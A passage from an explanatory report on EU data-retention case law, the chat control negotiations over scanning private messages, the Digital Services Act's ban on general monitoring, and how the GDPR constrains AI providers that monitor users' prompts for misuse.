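National retention laws remained in force. The day after the judgment, the Swedish phone company Tele2 Sverige told its regulator that it would stop keeping the records, and the regulator ordered it to continue. In Britain, the politician Tom Watson and others challenged a 2014 act that let ministers make companies keep records for up to a year. In Tele2 Sverige (2016), the Court decided both cases together and held that states may not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime. The ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on confidentiality in electronic communications, allows storage only as an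 exception, and these laws had made it the rule. The Court accepted targeted retention to fight serious crime, and said that police should normally get approval from a court or independent body before they see the data.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, then challenged French rules on retention and on automated analysis by intelligence services. The Court heard the case with a challenge to Belgium's retention law. Governments argued that national security lies outside EU law. In 2020 the Court ruled that EU law still applied because the rules placed duties on private companies. It kept its ban on general retention for fighting crime, but allowed general retention when a state faces a genuine and serious threat to national security, for a limited period and subject to review by a court or independent body.

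The 2020 judgment also covers software that searches everyone's records for suspicious patterns. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) lists the conditions. A state may order such a search only for national security and for a limited time, and must publish general information about it. The criteria must be reliable, non-discriminatory and fixed in advance, not learned by the system, and a person must check each match. Many AI providers' misuse classifiers learn from examples, and it is unclear whether one that stops learning before use counts as fixed in advance.

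The fourth case, also brought by La Quadrature du Net and decided in 2024, concerned a French agency that pursues illegal file-sharing. Copyright holders gave the agency the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) of people sharing films or music, and the agency asked internet companies for the subscribers' names. Although copyright infringement is not a serious crime, the Court allowed this because an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who breaks the law entirely online. It required the companies to keep the different kinds of data strictly separate so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's private life. It also required a court or independent body to approve further requests once repeated matches could begin to reveal the person's interests or opinions.

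Taken together, the rulings leave states these options.

| Purpose | What a state may make companies keep | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat, a limited period and outside review |
| Serious crime | Traffic and location data selected by person, place, time or another objective test | Only what is strictly necessary |
| Serious crime | Everyone's IP addresses | A limited period |
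| Any crime | Everyone's basic subscriber details, and IP addresses under the 2024 conditions | Strict separation of IP addresses from other data |

Under this case law, storing data and accessing it are separate interferences, and each needs its own justification. A promise that police will rarely open the files therefore does not make general retention lawful. The authorities may use data for the purpose that justified keeping it, or for a more important one, but not for a less important one. France's rules appear to let investigators of serious crimes that don't threaten national security access data that companies hold on national security grounds, which seems to strain this principle.

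### The governments' reply

According to Root.cz's Czech report *Uchovávání dat o síťovém provozu v EU opět na scéně*, governments discussed a plan in 2025 to keep data on everybody, on the grounds that police cannot know in advance where a crime will happen or whose records will help to solve it. The plan covered phone companies, cloud storage, VPN services and messaging apps such as Signal.

The argument has force because an investigator who identifies a suspect in May may need to know where that person's phone was in March, and an order to start recording in May comes too late. The Court's answer leaves some of those cases unsolved, because solving them would require a record of everyone's movements.

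Estonia has called targeted retention technically impractical. Belgium and Denmark have tried it, with laws from 2022 that select places partly by their crime rates. Belgium's law requires retention in judicial districts with at least three serious offences a year per 1,000 inhabitants, with longer periods where the rate is higher. Denmark's law selects three-by-three-kilometre squares where reports of serious crime, or residents convicted of it, are at least 1.5 times the national average. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of privacy groups, calls both laws "general and indiscriminate data retention in disguise". The criticism is strongest where a threshold is so low that most of the country meets it. Recorded crime also depends on where police look, so selecting places by crime rate can preserve a bias, much like an audit system that learns from its own selections.

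A state can also make the national security exception permanent. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that France's chief prosecutors have affirmed a serious national security threat continuously since 1994, and the country's highest courts have accepted general data retention on that ground.

The evidence that data retention solves crimes is thin. A 2020 study for the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that police forces could not say in how many cases the data had been decisive. An academic study published in 2026 compared 11 countries between 2000 and 2019 and found that crime began to fall only a year or more after a retention law took effect. The fall seemed to come from people believing they were being watched rather than from more arrests. This is some support for retention, but the same belief might also discourage lawful conversations.

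Most governments want to keep data for about a year. In figures from 2011, about 70% of the data police requested was no more than three months old and about 90% was no more than six months old, which suggests that a shorter period would serve most requests. The remaining tenth probably relates disproportionately to crimes that are discovered late, such as fraud and child abuse.

Germany's cabinet has proposed a narrower law that would make internet companies keep IP addresses for three months. Privacy groups prefer a "quick freeze", under which police order a company to preserve a suspect's existing records before it deletes them. This is a simple form of flagged monitoring, but police get nothing if the company has already deleted the data.

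### A new retention law, and a wider reading of the 2024 ruling

The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and planned to finish an assessment of possible EU-wide rules by March 2026, with a proposal by the end of June if the results supported one. By July it had not published the assessment. González Vidal and Mildebrath wrote that the prospects had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. The Commission appears not to have made a proposal by early December.

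The next important ruling may come from a case about Belgium's 2022 law. On September 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let a state require general retention if companies kept each category of data completely separate throughout, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about private lives. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had argued that the 2024 ruling cannot justify wider retention of these data. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

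Szpunar found Belgium's law unlawful even under his more permissive test. Part of the law covers data that phone and internet companies hold to combat fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches. These purposes are closer to an AI company's reasons for keeping prompts than any others in these cases. The law did not require companies to keep the records separate, and in some circumstances it let them decide which data they needed and extend the storage period themselves. If lawmakers applied his test to AI providers, cross-session analysis would lose most of its value, because it combines records that providers would have to keep apart.

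### Scanning private messages

A second dispute concerns what people say and send. Some email and messaging companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Their software compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and some companies also use classifiers to find signs of grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them.

Until December 2020, only the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governed this scanning. A change in definitions then brought messaging and webmail under the stricter ePrivacy Directive. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 so that companies could keep scanning. On March 26, 2026, the European Parliament rejected an extension, and the exemption expired on April 3, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the law's successor.

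The Council, which represents the member governments, sent Parliament a proposal to revive it. Rejecting the proposal at that stage required an absolute majority of members, or 360 votes. The Brussels Times' *MEPs amend surveillance rules, online abuse detection faces stalled progress* reports that members voted 314 to 276 for rejection on July 9, so the proposal survived. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Abstimmung über "Chatkontrolle"* (2026), earlier extensions had failed because most members wanted checks only on concrete suspicion.

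Parliament secured an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council accepted this on July 23 so that scanning could resume, and the new exemption allowing scanning runs until April 3, 2028. Governments said their agreement did not commit them to the same exclusion in a permanent law, according to Internazionale's *EU countries to restore interim measure on allowing Big Tech to fight* (2026). France, in a statement published with the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), called the wording of the exclusion "very broad".

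The exemption remains voluntary, and AI providers might find its duties uncomfortable. Companies that use it must choose the least intrusive technology available and delete data immediately if they find no suspected abuse. They must also publish the number and rate of their false positives, with the first reports due around the end of January 2027. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes such a rate for its misuse classifiers.

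### Compulsory scanning of suspects or voluntary scanning of everyone

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. Services would assess the risk of abuse and reduce it. Where that failed, a court or independent authority could issue a detection order requiring the service to scan for abuse material for up to 24 months, or for grooming for up to 12. Mondaq's *Chat Control*, named after the critics' term for the proposal, explains that these orders could have applied to encrypted services.

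In 2023 Parliament excluded encrypted messages and limited scanning orders to people under reasonable suspicion. The EDPB warned that Parliament's definition of suspicion did not by itself guarantee that orders would stay targeted. The Council could not agree on compulsory scanning, so in late 2025 it dropped the requirement and proposed making permanent the exemption that allows voluntary scanning.

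*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a dispute in which Parliament would force services to scan suspects, while the other side would let services choose to scan all users. Parliament's version would affect far fewer people, even though it is mandatory.

A negotiating round on September 29 ended without agreement on private messages. The Council's Irish presidency had proposed that services draw up "search plans" covering specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, a report by the German site netzpolitik.org, the Council feared that targeting individuals alone would lead to fewer detections.

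In late November, Parliament was still insisting on targeted searches with a judge's permission, and *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported talk of going around its negotiators. The parties have planned a final round of negotiations for December 8. TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes a leaked cable in which Germany, France and Spain support voluntary scans that would also look for unknown material and grooming.

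More than 600 scientists urged the institutions in early December to adopt Parliament's approach. They argued that nobody can yet build a detector for new material or grooming with error rates "below a few percent". On a service carrying a billion messages a day, a grooming detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 10 million false flags daily. If judges limited the same detector to 10,000 suspects who each sent 50 messages a day, it would produce about 5,000. Matching against known images makes far fewer mistakes, though the scientists say offenders can evade it and it can still lead to false accusations.

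Child-protection groups think the number of offenders is too large for that approach. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and works to remove them, told TechRadar in July that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake. Its technology chief had earlier warned in *Europe is about to make it illegal to protect children online* (Sexton, 2026) that the April lapse would have a "catastrophic effect" on children's safety. If police first learn of many offenders through scans, a rule that requires suspicion before scanning would remove one of the main sources of suspicion.

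Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had said they would continue voluntary child-protection measures on their messaging services during the lapse from April to July. To the extent that those measures included scanning, a drop in reports during those months would understate the loss from ending scanning completely.

Patrick Breyer, a former member of Parliament for the Pirate Party, objects to voluntary as well as compulsory scanning. According to Euronews (2025), he called the Council's version a "Trojan Horse" that would legitimise mass surveillance without warrants. The preamble to the law that restored the exemption supports part of his objection, as it states that a company's own scanning interferes with the privacy of all its users, whatever the company's reasons.

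### The ban on general monitoring obligations

The Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022, bars states from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries, such as internet access companies and social networks, to monitor what they carry or store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. An EU directive from 2000 contained a similar ban. The EU's Court of Justice relied on it in 2011, when SABAM, a Belgian music rights society, wanted the internet company Scarlet to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs. The Court held that a judge could not order this, partly because the filter would have to examine everyone's communications.

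Authorities may still issue specific orders. In 2019 the Court ruled that an Austrian court could order Facebook to remove copies of a post that the Austrian court had found illegal, and posts with essentially the same message, because software could search for defined content without judging everything users wrote. A detection order for known abuse images resembles that search, while an order to look for grooming is closer to the filter SABAM wanted. EU lawmakers could write an exception to the Digital Services Act into a later law, but they could not override the Charter.

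The ban restricts states, so a company may still choose to monitor everyone. Under the Act, an intermediary does not lose its legal protection just because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled, because it stores what users write but produces the answers itself.

Classification as a hosting service would matter in a case like Tumbler Ridge, because hosting services must promptly tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The danger need not be imminent, and imminence is the most likely point at which OpenAI's own threshold failed. The duty covers only what a company already knows, so the company does not have to search.

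### The rules for an AI provider's own monitoring

Governments can also push companies into monitoring without ordering it. For example, a provider may decide to monitor its users to meet the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks. The retention rulings would limit a law that explicitly required providers to store everyone's prompts, but the GDPR is the main limit on a provider that chooses to store them.

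The ePrivacy Directive probably does not cover ordinary prompts, because it protects communications between people and a chatbot is not a person. AI providers are therefore in much the same position as messaging companies were before the directive was extended to them in December 2020. If a provider let users write to one another, it might need an exemption like the one for child sexual abuse material before it could scan those messages. The present exemption covers no other kind of misuse.

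Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. Consent suits opt-in monitoring. For universal monitoring, the most likely ground is "legitimate interests", which requires that the provider has a lawful aim, that the monitoring is no more intrusive than necessary, and that the user's rights do not outweigh the aim. Preventing fraud and protecting network security can qualify as aims. Scoring a prompt and then deleting it should meet these requirements more easily than storing it for 30 days. A provider that stores everything would have to show that storing only flagged or sampled prompts would miss too many campaigns made up of innocent-looking requests.

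Data about health, religion, politics and sex life is harder to monitor lawfully, because the GDPR generally forbids processing it without a specific exception, and legitimate interests is not one of them. A classifier that reads every conversation will read many about illness. The Council's October position on reforming the GDPR would allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. This is still a negotiating position, and the phrase "operating AI systems" leaves unclear whether misuse monitoring would qualify.

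Flagged users can also ask for a copy of their data and object to monitoring that relies on legitimate interests, though the provider can reject the objection if it has compelling reasons. If software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can usually demand human review. Closing an account that a freelance programmer depends on plausibly counts as such a decision, though closing a hobbyist's account may not.

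When a business buys access to a model, the GDPR usually makes the business responsible for the data and the AI company its processor, which acts only on the business's instructions. A provider that examines the text for its own safety purposes probably becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal ground. This helps explain why European customers had so much paperwork when Anthropic began keeping their prompts, and why they like storage they control.
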